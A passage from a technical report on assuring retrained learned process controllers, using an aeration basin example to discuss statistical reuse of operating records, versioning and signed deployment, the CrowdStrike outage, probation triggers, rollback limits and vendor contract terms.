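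In the worst case that Zhao and colleagues consider, a longer failure-free record for the old version can eventually increase the number of miles the new one needs. At first, more failure-free miles suggest that both versions are safe. Beyond a certain point, they suggest that the old version was exceptionally good, which leaves more room for the new one to be worse than both the old version and the target. This happens because the confidence figure covers only whether the new version is worse, not how much worse it could be. Engineers who could also show that any loss of safety is small would avoid much of the problem.

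*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) estimates how much new evidence old evidence can replace. In its example, a self-driving car moves from winter to summer conditions. The engineers are 90 percent confident that summer is no more dangerous, and 80 percent confident in advance that the failure probability is very low in each season. With 200 failure-free summer scenarios, adding 1,000 failure-free winter ones raises confidence in the car's summer safety from 0.844 to about 0.899. The winter scenarios replace about 120 summer ones, or roughly eight to one, and further winter scenarios add less and less. The software in the example stays the same. The paper recognises retraining as another change that puts old evidence in doubt, but leaves changes to the system for future work, so the ratio for a retrained controller could be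 better or worse.

### What counts as a demand in continuous control?

A learned controller acts continuously, unlike a reactor's shutdown system, which acts only on demand. Littlewood and Strigini recommend measuring continuously acting systems by their failures per unit of time, which is why the basin example used hours.

Counting smaller units doesn't create more evidence. The basin's controller makes four decisions an hour, or 2,880 in a 720-hour month. Dividing 3 by 2,880 gives one failure in 960 decisions, which is again one in 240 hours.

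The choice matters more when most of the danger comes from rare events. Suppose the incumbent and the candidate both handle ordinary days easily, and only storms could cause a breach. Then each storm counts as one demand, and calm hours are almost irrelevant. If a version has handled two storms in its month without failing, the 95 percent upper bound on its chance of failing in the next one is 78 percent (calculated with the exact equation, because 3/n is inaccurate for so few trials). After 20 storms without a failure, perhaps a year's worth, the bound is 14 percent. A bound of 1 percent would take 299 such storms, or about 15 years.

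A dry July therefore adds 720 clean hours to the record but no evidence about storms. Keeping separate counts for storms, cold weather, failed instruments and normal operation would make such gaps visible. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, describe a similar log for software that monitors a self-driving car. The log counts each of the monitor's decisions as one demand, however many sensor readings went into it, and labels the decision with the software version and operating conditions.

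They also show that vague failure records can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, as when a log records a failure but not whether the monitor raised a false alarm or missed a real danger. For the basin, a log should at least distinguish too little air from too much.

Operator interventions also need separate treatment. If an operator raises the oxygen target by hand during a storm and ammonia stays low, the storm shows little about what the controller would have done alone. Salako and Muhammad deal with the same problem by reconstructing what would have happened without the intervention, and warn that the answer depends on the model used for the reconstruction. Counting such storms as failures is harsher but safer than leaving them out of the record. Operators tend to step in when the controller is performing poorly, so leaving those storms out could make its record look better than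 it should.

### When successive hours are alike

The 3/n rule assumes that each hour is an independent trial. But in a basin, an hour with high ammonia is likely to be followed by another, because the bacteria and the incoming load change slowly.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, use a model that allows for this. It has two quantities: x, the overall probability of failure, and λ, the probability that one failure directly follows another. The chance of n clean trials is

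(1 − x) × [1 − (1 − λ)x/(1 − x)]ⁿ⁻¹

When λ equals x, the trials are independent and the formula reduces to (1 − x)ⁿ. Suppose the basin's controller fails in one hour out of 240 on average. If the hours were independent, it would have a 5 percent chance of a month without a failure. With λ = 0.9, failures come in spells that last ten hours on average, so there are far fewer spells and the chance of a month without a failure rises to about 74 percent. The upper bound on the share of failing hours also rises, from 0.4 percent to about 4 percent. The bound on how often a new spell begins hardly changes, so clustering matters most when long spells do much more harm than short ones.

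In the extreme case, λ = 1, the outcome of the first trial determines the outcomes of all the others. A system that fails with probability 0.0001 then has a 99.99 percent chance of showing no failures however long the test lasts, so trials after the first add no evidence.

Salako and Zhao don't require engineers to know λ. In their main example, the engineers put a 5 percent probability on positive dependence like this and 5 percent on negative dependence, where successes tend to follow failures. Their target is a pfd below 0.0001. As clean tests accumulate, the worst-case confidence rises, peaks and then falls towards zero. The doubt about positive dependence causes the fall, and the doubt about negative dependence has no visible effect. After a very long clean run, the worst-case calculation gives more and more weight to the possibility that the tests couldn't have revealed a failure. They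 may have been too easy, or someone may have missed the failures.

A basin's clean record could plausibly be due to a long dry spell, which is an easy test, or to an ammonia probe that reads low, which would hide every breach. The engineers can check the probe against laboratory samples, and they can wait for bad weather before counting the record as evidence of how the controller handles it. Both steps would be more useful than calculating the confidence to another decimal place.

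Salako and Zhao's model can't represent a failure probability that changes when someone updates the software, or dependence that follows the seasons. So it can correct one version's record for slow changes in the basin, but engineers need the comparison of old and new systems to apply that record to an updated version. None of these papers combines the two methods for a retrained controller.

### Where could the confidence come from?

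In these methods, the old record counts toward the new version only through c, and Littlewood and colleagues know of no case in which anyone has assigned c a value. They suggest several sources for a value when the software is conventional. A programmer who fixes a known bug usually improves the program, so a c of at least 0.5 is reasonable. A new version that adds a safety check to the old one justifies a higher c, though the check could introduce a fault.

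These arguments fit retraining poorly, because retraining can alter responses that have nothing to do with the reason for the update, whereas a bug fix changes a few lines for a known reason. They fit better when the engineers keep the incumbent's weights and add a check, such as a rule for a failed ammonia probe, because most of the old behaviour is then unchanged. For full retraining, the regression tests described earlier are the most direct support for c, to the extent that their scenarios represent the conditions the plant will meet.

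The history of earlier updates could also help. If the engineers start with no opinion about a method and it succeeds n times out of n, the expected probability that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2), according to Littlewood and Strigini. Eight updates that each proved no worse than the version before would support a c of 0.9. A c of 0.99 would require 98 such updates, which would take more than eight years at one a month. But the engineers can't directly observe whether an update was no worse, since a month is too short to distinguish a version that fails every ten weeks from one that fails every twenty.

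The engineers can observe whether each version ran for its month without a failure. Suppose twelve monthly versions all did. If the engineers can treat the versions as independent products of the same procedure, the 95 percent upper bound on the chance that the next version has a failure in its month is 1 − 0.05^(1/12), or 22 percent. Pooling all 8,640 hours as if one controller had run them gives the same figure. So the old record can still count when retraining is frequent, provided that it is evidence about the retraining procedure and the next version is a typical product of that procedure.

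That condition is hard to meet. Freezing the inputs, code and tests in the change plan makes the versions more alike, but an update made because the plant has new diffusers is not a typical product of the old procedure. Littlewood and Strigini point out that engineers have no accepted way to measure how similar two programs are, or how much a given difference should change their expectations. The 22 percent figure also describes the average version, so it can't show whether a particular version is bad.

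The same difficulty limits "proven in use" arguments, which support a safety claim with a system's operating history. Standards such as IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronic systems, allow such evidence. But according to Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, the standards don't specify how much weight it should have after a change, so assessors tend to accept all of the old record or none of it. Engineers have long built trust in machines through a series of small improvements. Littlewood and Strigini note that this works only if each version operates long enough to establish a convincing record of its own, and that even then, fixes to some large programs eventually become as likely to do harm as good.

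When a new controller starts running, engineers need enough confidence only for the first stretch of operation, not for its whole lifetime. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) describes this approach for a new type of aircraft. At certification, the authorities need enough confidence for only the first six months or so, when few aircraft will be flying. If those flights are free of failures, they give confidence for the next period, with a larger fleet. The basin's engineers could similarly rely on c for a candidate's first weeks and on its own record after that. With monthly retraining, though, they would replace each version while its record was still short, and would have to rely on c again for the next one.

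## How are versions recorded, released and rolled back?

Operating hours count as evidence for a version only if the engineers can show that this version was in control at the time. They may also need to restore an older version at short notice, perhaps years after the person who trained it has left. Both tasks depend on what the engineers stored when they released each version.

### What to store

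A controller's behaviour depends on its inputs, limits, code and runtime software as well as its weights, so restoring the old weights may not restore the old behaviour. For example, networks usually receive scaled readings,

scaled reading = (reading − mean) ÷ standard deviation

where the mean and standard deviation come from the training data. Suppose the incumbent's training data had a mean ammonia concentration of 2.0 milligrams per litre and a standard deviation of 0.5. In the candidate's data, the food factory raised these figures to 2.4 and 0.8. The candidate performs badly, and a technician restores the old weights but leaves the new scaling constants in place. A reading of 3.0 now reaches the old network as 0.75 instead of 2.0. The network treats it as about 2.4 milligrams per litre and supplies too little air. The software reports no error, because 0.75 is a perfectly normal input.

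One remedy is to store everything that runs in one package. Siemens' *AI Suite on Industrial Edge* describes a kit that packages a model with its data interfaces, runtime requirements and surrounding logic so that it can run offline. An old package may also need old libraries, and Siemens says its inference server can run models with either an older or a newer version of Python.

A package lets engineers run a version again, but it isn't enough to train that version again, which they might do to find out whether a fault came from the data or the code. In *A New Process Model for the Comprehensive Management of Machine Learning Models*, Weber, Hirmer and colleagues describe an illustrative factory whose data scientists want to return to a promising experiment from a few weeks earlier but can't remember the set-up, so they start from scratch.

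For the basin, a full record might contain the following.

| Item | What the engineers need it for |
|---|---|
| Package with weights, scaling constants, limits, code and libraries | Running the version again |
| List of instruments, with units and calibration dates | Checking that each input still means what it did |
| Frozen copy of the training data, with training code, settings and seed | Training the version again and tracing a fault |
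| Test results, including the failed scenarios | Knowing the version's weaknesses before relying on it again |
| Diffuser type, connected factories and other plant details at release | Judging whether the version still fits the plant |
| Approver, date, conditions and exact file approved | Showing that the running version is the reviewed one |

Control-system vendors have offered version control for ordinary configuration for decades. *Experion PKS CEE based Controller Specifications and Technical Data* (2003), a Honeywell specification, describes an audit trail for each item, retrieval of any stored version, and a report of the changes, additions and deletions between two versions. An engineer can read such a report for hand-written logic, but it would be useless for comparing two trained networks, which may differ in nearly every weight.

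Version numbers can be unreliable labels. Rockwell Automation's manual page *View the History of Elements* warns that a revision number might change when staff move a project to another repository. A hash, which is a short code calculated from a file's contents, is safer because in practice any edit to the file changes it.

The plant also has to keep old versions for as long as it may need them. A recent release of Rockwell's archiving software can automatically delete archived versions and audit records to keep its database fast, according to the company's *FactoryTalk Software Version History*. The basin's engineers should exempt the incumbent and the reference version from any automatic deletion.

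The operating log has to identify the version that produced each action. Automation Inside's *MLOps for OT*, a trade article, recommends linking every prediction to the model version, the input-processing version and a snapshot of the configuration. This is harder for a controller that updates itself. MathWorks' *Adaptive MPC Control of Nonlinear Chemical Reactor Using Online Model Estimation* describes an example in which software re-estimates the plant model at every control interval. At the basin's fifteen-minute interval, that would produce about 35,000 models a year. With 50 parameters each, they would take only about 14 megabytes to store, but nobody could review them all. The plant would instead have to review and version the estimating software and its limits.

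### From the training computer to the plant

Bruckner, Kupser and colleagues, in *Automated Cloud-to-Edge Deployment of Industrial AI Models with Siemens Industrial Edge*, describe how a model can get from the cloud to a factory floor. The developer stores the trained model in a registry, a catalogue of versions. Software packages the model with its code and libraries, and the package goes into cloud storage after a test. A model manager on the factory's IT network then receives a message that the package is ready and downloads it through a temporary link, rather than having the cloud push it to the factory. Plant staff use the manager to deploy the package to the computers that will run it.

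The basin's engineers could use the same route with a few additions. The registry entry would include the hash, the training data and the test results. The approval would quote the hash so that it applies to one exact file. The approver would also sign the file digitally, and the model manager would check the signature and hash before accepting the file. Bruckner and colleagues describe secure messaging but neither of these checks.

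The regression tests should be complete before the package enters the plant's network. Siemens says its model manager handles versions, staged rollout and rollback, while training and data set validation are done in the development environment.

Activation can be very quick. Beckhoff's *Updating the AI model*, a manual page for its control software, explains how to swap a model without stopping the control program, as long as the order and shape of the model's inputs and outputs stay the same. The program closes the old model and loads the new one, and it can't request any output in between. This is harmless for the basin if the swap fits between two decisions, because the base-layer loop holds the last oxygen target. A controller that acts every few milliseconds would need something else to supply its output during the swap.

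Beckhoff's software also uses a hash, but it covers only the data types of the inputs and outputs. It stays the same when the weights change, so it can't identify the version. It also wouldn't reveal a mismatch between a model that expects ammonium as nitrogen and a probe that reports the whole ion, because both readings are single numbers of the same type. When the interface changes, Beckhoff recommends revising the source code and retesting the project before loading it, which requires a stop. The manual includes no retest for when only the model changes, so the plant has to add its own.

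The candidate's first action may need a limit, because it can differ sharply from the incumbent's last. If the incumbent's last target was 1.6 milligrams per litre and the candidate's first would be 1.1, the engineers could limit changes to 0.1 per decision for the first day. The basin's target would then reach 1.1 in five steps, and an operator would have about an hour to object.

### The CrowdStrike failure

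New data for a fixed program can cause failures when it gets a lighter release process than new code, as happened at the security company CrowdStrike in July 2024. CrowdStrike sends two kinds of update to the software on its customers' computers. Sensor releases contain code and machine-learning models. Rapid Response Content contains rules for spotting attacks, which the installed code reads, and the company classes it as configuration data. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review* (2024), the company released one of these content updates at 04:09 UTC on 19 July as part of regular operations, and it crashed Windows computers that received it.

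CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to February, when a new sensor release introduced a type of rule with 21 input fields but the code supplied only 20 values. The twelve automated test cases used a wildcard, which matches anything, in the last field, so the program never needed the missing value. The first several content updates of this type did the same, and the July update was the first to require a real comparison. It passed the checking software, which was written on the assumption that 21 values would arrive. The sensor then tried to read the missing value from memory beyond the end of the list, and the system crashed. Ten days later, about 99 percent of the Windows sensors were back online.

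TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* reports, from the company's preliminary review, that content updates had not gone through the same internal tests and reviews as software updates. CrowdStrike has since added tests that put a real value in every field. It also releases each content update to successively larger groups, waiting after each step, and lets customers choose when and where to install it.

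New weights can also make an unchanged program run code that earlier weights never reached. Suppose the incumbent never set an oxygen target above 2.2, and the link to the base-layer loop mishandles anything higher. The fault would stay hidden through a year of clean operation, then appear when a candidate sets a target of 2.4 in its first storm. Engineers can look for such faults by sending every permitted target through the real control hardware. However, a poor controller may be harder to notice than a crashed computer, so a short waiting period would protect the basin less well than it would protect computers.

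### Releasing to one unit first

ZEDEDA, which sells software for managing computers at industrial sites, advises customers to install a new model on a small group of machines, watch it for 24 to 48 hours and then widen the release gradually. A treatment plant with parallel trains (similar process lines fed by the same sewage) can similarly run the new controller on one train and the current one on the rest.

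All the trains run in the same weather and at nearly the same load, so comparing them with each other is fairer than comparing this month with last. The engineers still have to allow for differences that existed before the update. If train 1 used 3 percent more power than the others before the update and uses 1 percent more afterwards, the candidate has probably saved about 2 percent.

Trains that share equipment also affect one another. If several trains draw air from one main pipe and the candidate controller closes its valves, the pressure in the pipe rises and the other trains get more air until their own control loops respond.

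Phaidra's *Autonomous AI control of mission critical cooling at Merck* (2024), a vendor's account, shows how a good result on one unit can weaken when controllers run every unit. Merck's site at West Point, Pennsylvania, has four connected chiller plants. In a month-long trial at one of them in 2021, staff applied a learned controller's recommendations by hand, and the plant used 16.2 percent less energy than under its programmed rules. In 2022 Phaidra gave each plant its own controller with closed-loop authority, and the results were weaker than in the trial. Phaidra and Merck concluded that the plants needed to work together, and in early 2023 they added a fifth controller to divide the load among them. The trial was also short and run by hand, so the connections between the plants may explain only part of the difference. These were first deployments, but a retrained version could have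 the same problem, so after a successful trial on one unit, the full set of units needs its own trial period.

A plant with a single unit can run the two versions on alternate days, much as the cooling trials alternated a learned and a rule-based controller. Because a week has an odd number of days, each version runs once on each day of the week over two weeks. The two-hour settling period in those trials would be too short for a basin, whose bacteria may take days or weeks to respond to a change in oxygen.

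The basin's engineers might therefore switch versions every week and ignore the first two days after each switch. Twelve weeks would give each version 30 usable days. They should vary the day on which they switch, or they would discard the same two weekdays every time. This schedule would still compare only fast effects, such as blower power and the response to the morning peak. If one version slowly weakens the bacteria, the other version has to run with the weakened bacteria too, and both look worse.

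Alternation doesn't limit the harm a bad candidate can do while it runs the whole basin. To limit it, the engineers could let the candidate control only in dry weather on weekdays, when they are at work, and only within a narrow band of oxygen targets. But they wouldn't learn how it handles storms until it eventually had to run the basin during one.

### Probation and rollback triggers

After activation, the candidate should go through a probation period while the incumbent stays ready to take over. The conditions for ending the trial should be set beforehand, so that the night operator does not have to argue about whether the results are bad enough to stop it. The figures below are only an example for the basin.

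| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| Ammonia above 4.0 milligrams per litre in two successive readings | Fixed oxygen target of 2.5 at once |
| No valid output for two decisions | Fixed oxygen target of 2.5 at once |
| Oxygen target rising and falling by more than 0.3 at six successive decisions | Return to the incumbent |
| Weekly blower power over 5 percent above the incumbent's at similar load and temperature | Engineer reviews within a day, then decides |
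| Ammonia probe more than 0.5 from the laboratory sample | Fixed oxygen target of 2.5 until the probe is repaired |

The last trigger does not return control to the incumbent because the incumbent reads the same faulty probe.

Separating mild from serious deviations avoids an emergency response to every small one. In a laboratory-scale water plant, Kunze and colleagues used a network switch to check whether tank levels rose and fell as the process model predicted. The switch compared the rate of change with three reference rates and labelled the plant's state normal, warning or error. They suggest that a warning could prompt a reconfiguration, while an error should bring the plant to a safe state at once. Their prototype only labelled the state, but they envisage using the labels to switch between models.

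Sensitive triggers cause false alarms. If a trigger has a 0.1 percent chance of firing falsely in any hour, the chance of at least one false alarm in a 30-day probation is 1 − 0.999⁷²⁰, or about 51 percent. Requiring two bad hours in a row would cut this to well under 1 percent if the hours were independent. But conditions in the basin are similar from one hour to the next, so the improvement would be smaller. The engineers can measure the false-alarm rate by running the triggers on the incumbent controller's data from the past year.

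ZEDEDA's probation of 24 to 48 hours would catch a crash or a wrong unit, but a basin needs at least a week to go through its normal cycle of loads. It would make more sense to require both a minimum time and certain events, for example 30 days and two storms, so that dry weather extends the probation automatically.

### Why rollback does not undo an update

Rolling back a controller version restores the software but leaves the plant as the candidate left it. Suppose the candidate kept oxygen too low for three weeks and a fifth of the ammonia-consuming bacteria died off. Engineers often approximate the rate at which such bacteria remove ammonia as

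removal rate ∝ bacteria × oxygen ÷ (0.5 + oxygen)

With the full population and the incumbent's usual target of 1.6, the right-hand side is 1 × 1.6/2.1, or 0.76. With 80 percent of the bacteria and the maximum target of 2.5, it is 0.8 × 2.5/3.0, or 0.67. Even at the maximum target, the basin would remove about 12 percent less ammonia than usual until the bacteria recovered. The incumbent has never controlled a basin in that condition, so the engineers can't assume that it will work well.

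The plant's equipment may also have changed. In the earlier one-measurement example, if new equipment made the plant respond 40 percent more strongly, the incumbent's gain of 1.5 would act like 2.1, and restoring that controller would start a growing oscillation. An old version therefore has to pass the current tests before it can serve as a backup.

Instrument names, units and connections can change too. Bindings link variables in different controllers, so restoring only one controller could leave them mismatched. Rockwell Automation tells users who want an earlier version of a controller with "binding changes" to check out every affected controller first. If the basin's candidate came with a remapped ammonia probe, the engineers would have to restore the old mapping with the old weights, or keep the new mapping and convert the units.

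Controllers with an internal memory, such as a running average or a correction for past prediction errors, need recent data before they can act properly. According to Phaidra, the controllers at Merck keep receiving live readings while they are switched off, so they can respond to whatever changed in the meantime. The basin's incumbent controller could likewise run in shadow mode while the candidate is on probation.

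Engineers can sometimes undo one bad change to ordinary control software and keep the later ones. VTScada, a package for monitoring and controlling plants, lets users do this or return to a complete earlier version. Engineers can also restore a complete earlier version of a learned controller, but they can't undo a single change, because every training record may have influenced every weight. To remove the effect of one bad week of data, they have to retrain without it. When a VTScada user returns to an old version, the software makes a copy of it the new current version. This is good practice for learned controllers too, because it keeps the replaced version in the log. If engineers return to version 7 after running version 8 for three weeks, the copy of version 7 becomes version 9, and the log still includes the three weeks on version 8.

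Some systems store only one version to go back to. Atlas Copco's *Introduction to Controller Software and Data Management* explains that activating the stored software on an industrial tool controller moves the previous program into storage. A further update loads into the same position and presumably overwrites that program. If version 8 has a slow fault that nobody notices until version 9 is running, the only backup on the controller would be version 8. The plant needs its own copies of older versions and should practise restoring one before an emergency.

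The basin's change plan trains each candidate on the latest 12 to 24 months of data, so the weeks when the faulty version ran would automatically enter the next training set. If the readings from those weeks were wrong, the engineers should correct or exclude them. If only the actions were poor, the records may be unusually valuable, because they show how the basin responds to actions that the incumbent never takes. A prediction model can learn from them, but a method that imitates past actions would learn to repeat the mistakes. In either case, the engineers need to be able to find the affected weeks. Phaidra's *Prepare your DE Systems for AI Integration* (2023), a presentation for operators of district energy systems, advises keeping a central ledger of plant events and consistent data names, both of which would help.

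### What vendors document

Automation companies such as Siemens, Beckhoff, Rockwell and Atlas Copco publish instructions for storing, swapping or restoring software. Companies that sell predictive or learned controllers publish much less about versions.

AspenTech's *Aspen DMC3 Builder* describes a tool that manages predictive controllers from data collection to maintenance, and its *Aspen DMC3* advertises "continuous model improvement". The company does not appear to have a public manual explaining how the tool stores model versions or restores old ones. Honeywell's 2003 specification covers ordinary control configuration, so it is of little use for understanding how a plant would version a learned model today.

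Imubit, which sells learned controllers to refineries and other process plants, says its process model "updates continuously" and its controller trains offline by reinforcement learning. The company doesn't explain whether an updated process model changes the running controller or only the next one that engineers train. If it changes the running controller, a chemical plant could need a management-of-change review before each update. Imubit's product summary doesn't mention versions or rollback either.

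Phaidra's *Orchestrating AI factory cooling at gigawatt scale* (2026) reports that a cooling controller for a 100-megawatt cluster of AI processors first trained in simulation, then kept learning on the live system with "No human intervention". The company reports 80 percent fewer temperature spikes than with the previous control system. The account does not cover how Phaidra records successive versions, how it would notice that one was worse than the last, or what it would restore.

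Yokogawa gives the month when the new version of the ENEOS controller started and the reasons for the update, which is more than most vendors disclose about a single update. Many companies give manuals only to customers, so tools for recording versions and rolling them back may exist even where no public document describes them. A buyer should ask for the manual and a rollback demonstration.

### Who may retrain, and what the contract should settle

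Tractian's *AI learning feedback and adjustments*, a help page for software that monitors machine vibration, explains that a user can start retraining by selecting a machine and choosing "Retrain Model". After maintenance, the software waits five to seven days before relearning so that the machine's new behaviour can settle. A wrong result could cause a false alarm or hide a failing bearing, but the software doesn't control the plant. For a controller, permission to start training matters less than permission to install the result. Bruckner and colleagues let data scientists develop models freely in the cloud but put plant staff in charge of deployment.

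Changing a limit creates a new version, so changes to settings need permissions too. In Imubit's *Operate and monitor AI in production*, operators can change move limits and constraints directly, within ranges that engineers set. Engineers also set the priorities among controlled variables. The basin's control system could divide permissions the same way and log each change automatically.

Whoever starts a retrain should first find out why the controller got worse. Weber and colleagues describe a factory scenario in which a faulty temperature sensor spoils a model's predictions, and replacing the sensor fixes them. Two weeks later the predictions fail again. The data scientists say maintenance isn't their job, and the IT staff adapt the model to the new data because that seems easier than finding the cause. The business unit eventually gives up and returns to the manual method. If the IT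 staff had retrained the model during the first failure, it would have learned from the faulty sensor's readings, and its predictions would have been wrong once the sensor was replaced.

Ownership is harder to settle when a vendor does the retraining. The revised ENEOS model, for example, drew on work by both Yokogawa and the plant. Neither Imubit nor Phaidra appears to publish terms on who owns the plant's data or the model trained on it. A contract could, for example, give the plant ownership of its operating records and a permanent right to run any version trained on them, while the vendor keeps ownership of its general software. The contract should also state whether the vendor may use those records to train controllers for the plant's competitors.

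Contracts need particular care when the controller runs on the vendor's computers. Phaidra describes a cloud service at Merck that calculates setpoints remotely and sends them to the building's control system. A vendor could change the version of such a controller without any file entering the plant's network. A hash check at the network boundary would not detect the change, so the plant would depend on the notice its contract requires.

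If the service accepts test inputs, the plant's engineers could also check for changes themselves by submitting the same 200 recorded situations every night and comparing the returned setpoints with the previous night's. For a deterministic controller, any difference means that something has changed. Identical setpoints are weaker evidence that nothing has changed, because a change might affect only situations outside the 200.

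The basin's managers would want a few other terms in writing:

- The vendor supplies the test results and a list of changes before each release, and nothing goes live without the plant's approval.
- The plant can order a rollback at any hour, within a stated time, and can switch to its own conventional control without the vendor's help.
- The vendor keeps the last several versions in working order, together with their old libraries, and demonstrates a restoration once a year.
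- If the contract ends or the vendor fails, the plant receives a package that runs offline, or enough notice to return to conventional control.
- The vendor tells the plant about faults that other customers find in the same software.

A vendor may resist handing over an offline package because it contains much of what the company sells. The two sides could deposit the package with an independent escrow agent, who would release it only if the vendor stopped providing the service. The plant would have to test the deposited copy periodically, because a package that depends on the vendor's servers would be useless once the service ended.

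## Which updates should go back through shadow and advisory operation?

Good records and a working rollback make a bad update easier to reverse, but engineers still have to decide how much trial running each candidate update needs. Four positions cover most possible answers. Two are reconstructions, because no named author or company appears to defend them in full.

### Every new version is a new controller

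On this view, a retrained controller always returns to shadow mode and then to advisory mode, whatever the reason for the update. The argument runs as follows:

1. A learned controller's behaviour comes from its weights, and retraining can change all of them.
2. Evidence about one set of weights is therefore no reliable guide to another.
3. Shadow and advisory operation supply the missing evidence.

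This position is a reconstruction. Bradley, in *Change Control for AI Systems in Regulated Labs*, a trade article written partly with AI, calls any retrained model "functionally a new model", but recommends only a focused check when the new data resemble the old. Medical regulation once came closer to this position. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, reported that the FDA approved learning software only if it stayed fixed, and reviewed later updates separately. That review did not send the software back to an advisory stage, though.

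The ten Industrial Benchmark policies support the claim about weights, but retraining doesn't change the instruments, interlocks, base-layer loops or fallback, so earlier tests of those parts still count. The basin's behaviour in a storm does depend on the weights, which is a good reason to test every candidate's behaviour again.

Shadow and advisory operation may be the wrong tests, though. In the earlier one-measurement example, retraining raised the controller's gain from 1.5 to 2.1 and made the loop unstable. That candidate could run in shadow mode for six months without causing an oscillation, because the incumbent would be controlling the plant. Advisory mode could reveal the fault, but only if operators applied most of the candidate's moves on time. A simulation that checks the stability margin would probably find the fault the same day.

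### Restaging that depends on the change

Under this approach, an updated controller repeats only the stages that the change makes necessary. The reasoning depends on the change undermining only some of the earlier evidence, and on engineers being able to identify which evidence still holds.

This position has the most support from named sources, though none of it comes from process plants. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey on robots, recommends an impact analysis for every safety-relevant change. Minor changes may need only targeted regression tests, while changes to the robot's body, physical authority or core behaviour may require re-evaluating the whole system. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026), on AI-assisted engineering, would let engineers reuse evidence only if everything it depends on is unchanged. A new compiler, for example, may invalidate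 hardware-in-the-loop results but not the approval of the requirements.

*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) turns the idea into a procedure, which nobody has yet validated in practice. The procedure records which components each piece of evidence depends on and how strongly. If the dependence is critical, a major change to the component invalidates the evidence, a minor change requires a retest, and a patch only requires a person to confirm that the evidence still holds. Weaker dependence lowers the response by one or two steps.

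For the basin, a check that the ammonia probe reports the right units depends critically on the probe and hardly at all on the controller's weights, so it remains valid after retraining. A storm test depends critically on both, so it needs to be repeated.

The kind of change can be a poor guide to its effect. Two controllers trained on the same data can differ more in a particular situation than two trained on different data. The FDA's software guidance warns that changes to loosely structured code are more likely to have unintended effects than changes to modular code, and a neural network has very few internal boundaries. Bradley proposes judging an update by how much the behaviour changes against the original acceptance criteria, regardless of the size of the technical change. The kind of change can then set the minimum amount of testing, and an unexpected result can send the candidate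 back to an earlier stage.

Engineers may also overlook a dependency. Srivastava's cautious rule for this is that any change larger than a patch triggers a retest if a piece of evidence lists no dependencies. Researchers have tried to automate the search for affected evidence, but one method reviewed in *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* (2025) still needs people to remove false alarms.

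### A regression gate followed by probation

Under this approach, a candidate that passes the regression tests goes straight into closed-loop control for a trial period. Supporters of the approach must assume that the tests catch most regressions, that the rest show up during the trial, and that rollback happens before serious harm.

This position is a reconstruction from two practices. Luo and colleagues relied mainly on a unit-test score to decide whether to deploy a new cooling model. The probation comes from ZEDEDA's advice to watch a new model on a few machines for a day or two.

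Under FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017), a medical device manufacturer has to submit a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, even if routine tests find nothing unexpected. One reason not to rely on passing tests alone is that they cover the risks their designers thought of, and a significant change can create others. Someone who thinks tests are enough could answer that the FDA rule determines who must review the change and doesn't require a trial in advisory mode. The plant could ask outside engineers to extend the tests and still skip shadow and advisory operation.

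The belief that problems will show up in time is harder to defend. A dry month doesn't test how the controller handles storms, and rolling back does not revive bacteria that a poor version has starved of oxygen. The engineers can extend the probation until a storm arrives and keep the candidate within narrow limits until then. That works only while the tests still match the plant, which they may not after an equipment change.

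### Retraining within agreed limits as routine work

The most permissive position is to treat a refit like any other maintenance job, on the assumption that fixed limits and a fallback keep the harm from a bad version small and that newer data usually make the controller better. If so, testing and delaying an update would do more harm than good.

Luo and colleagues came closest to this in practice, since they retrained daily and describe no return to an earlier stage. They reported what they did at two sites without recommending it for other plants.

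A simulation by Feng and colleagues gives the position some support. A developer repeatedly retrained a diagnostic model on a growing set of patients, and the researchers compared policies for approving the updates. Approving every version untested gave an average sensitivity (the share of true cases detected) of 0.922 over the whole run. The policies that tested each version averaged between 0.825 and 0.845 because they were slower to approve good updates. But the first model was trained on only 20 patients, so each early update could improve it much more than an update could improve a controller with a year of data.

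The assumption about limits is weaker, because a controller can do harm within its permitted range, as it did when it held the oxygen target at 0.8 through a cold weekend. The engineers could also limit the results, switching automatically to the fallback when ammonia gets too high. That would protect the permit, but the controller could still waste power for weeks without tripping a limit. Routine updating therefore suits an office cooling plant with a good fallback better than a butadiene column, where a brief excursion may be expensive or dangerous.

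### Which earlier evidence does this change invalidate?

Each position fits some updates and not others. To tell which applies, the engineers can ask what earlier evidence the change invalidates. The candidate then re-enters at the stage that can replace that evidence.

Shadow mode can confirm that live readings arrive in the right form and that the candidate's outputs are plausible and on time. In advisory mode, operators also judge the candidate's proposals. Only closed-loop operation, which starts within narrow limits, shows how the plant responds when the candidate makes every decision.

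The table applies the question to seven kinds of change. Every candidate takes the regression tests first and then continues through any later stages.

| Change | Evidence it invalidates | Stage of re-entry | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| New data, same operating range | Tests of the old weights | Closed-loop probation | The plant, instruments and test suite are the same, so repeating the tests replaces most of what was lost |
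| New data, new range | Also the simulator and fallback limits in that range | Advisory mode in the new range, probation elsewhere | Nobody knows how well the candidate handles the new conditions, and operators can refuse bad advice |
| Changed hyperparameters (training settings) | Also the record of earlier refits | Closed-loop probation, after testing several training runs | The inputs and aim are the same, but past refits are a poorer guide to this one |
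| Changed architecture | Also timing tests and reused proofs | Shadow mode, then narrow closed loop | Live operation exposes late outputs and mishandled inputs |
| Changed objective or constraints | The pass marks, and operators' sense of normal behaviour | Advisory mode | The old tests measure the old aim, and people have to judge the new one |
| New sensors or actuators | Input or output checks, and for an actuator the simulator | Shadow mode for a sensor; step tests and advisory mode for an actuator | Live data can check a reading, but testing an actuator requires moving it |
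| Unchanged controller, modified plant | The operating record, simulator, stability margin and fallback | Fixed targets or advisory mode until step tests are complete, then narrow closed loop | The evidence describes a plant that no longer exists |

The last row is easy to miss because the software has not changed and every hash still matches. Yokogawa stated that the ENEOS model could stay in use after the plant was modified. That may be correct, but someone would have had to check it on the modified column.

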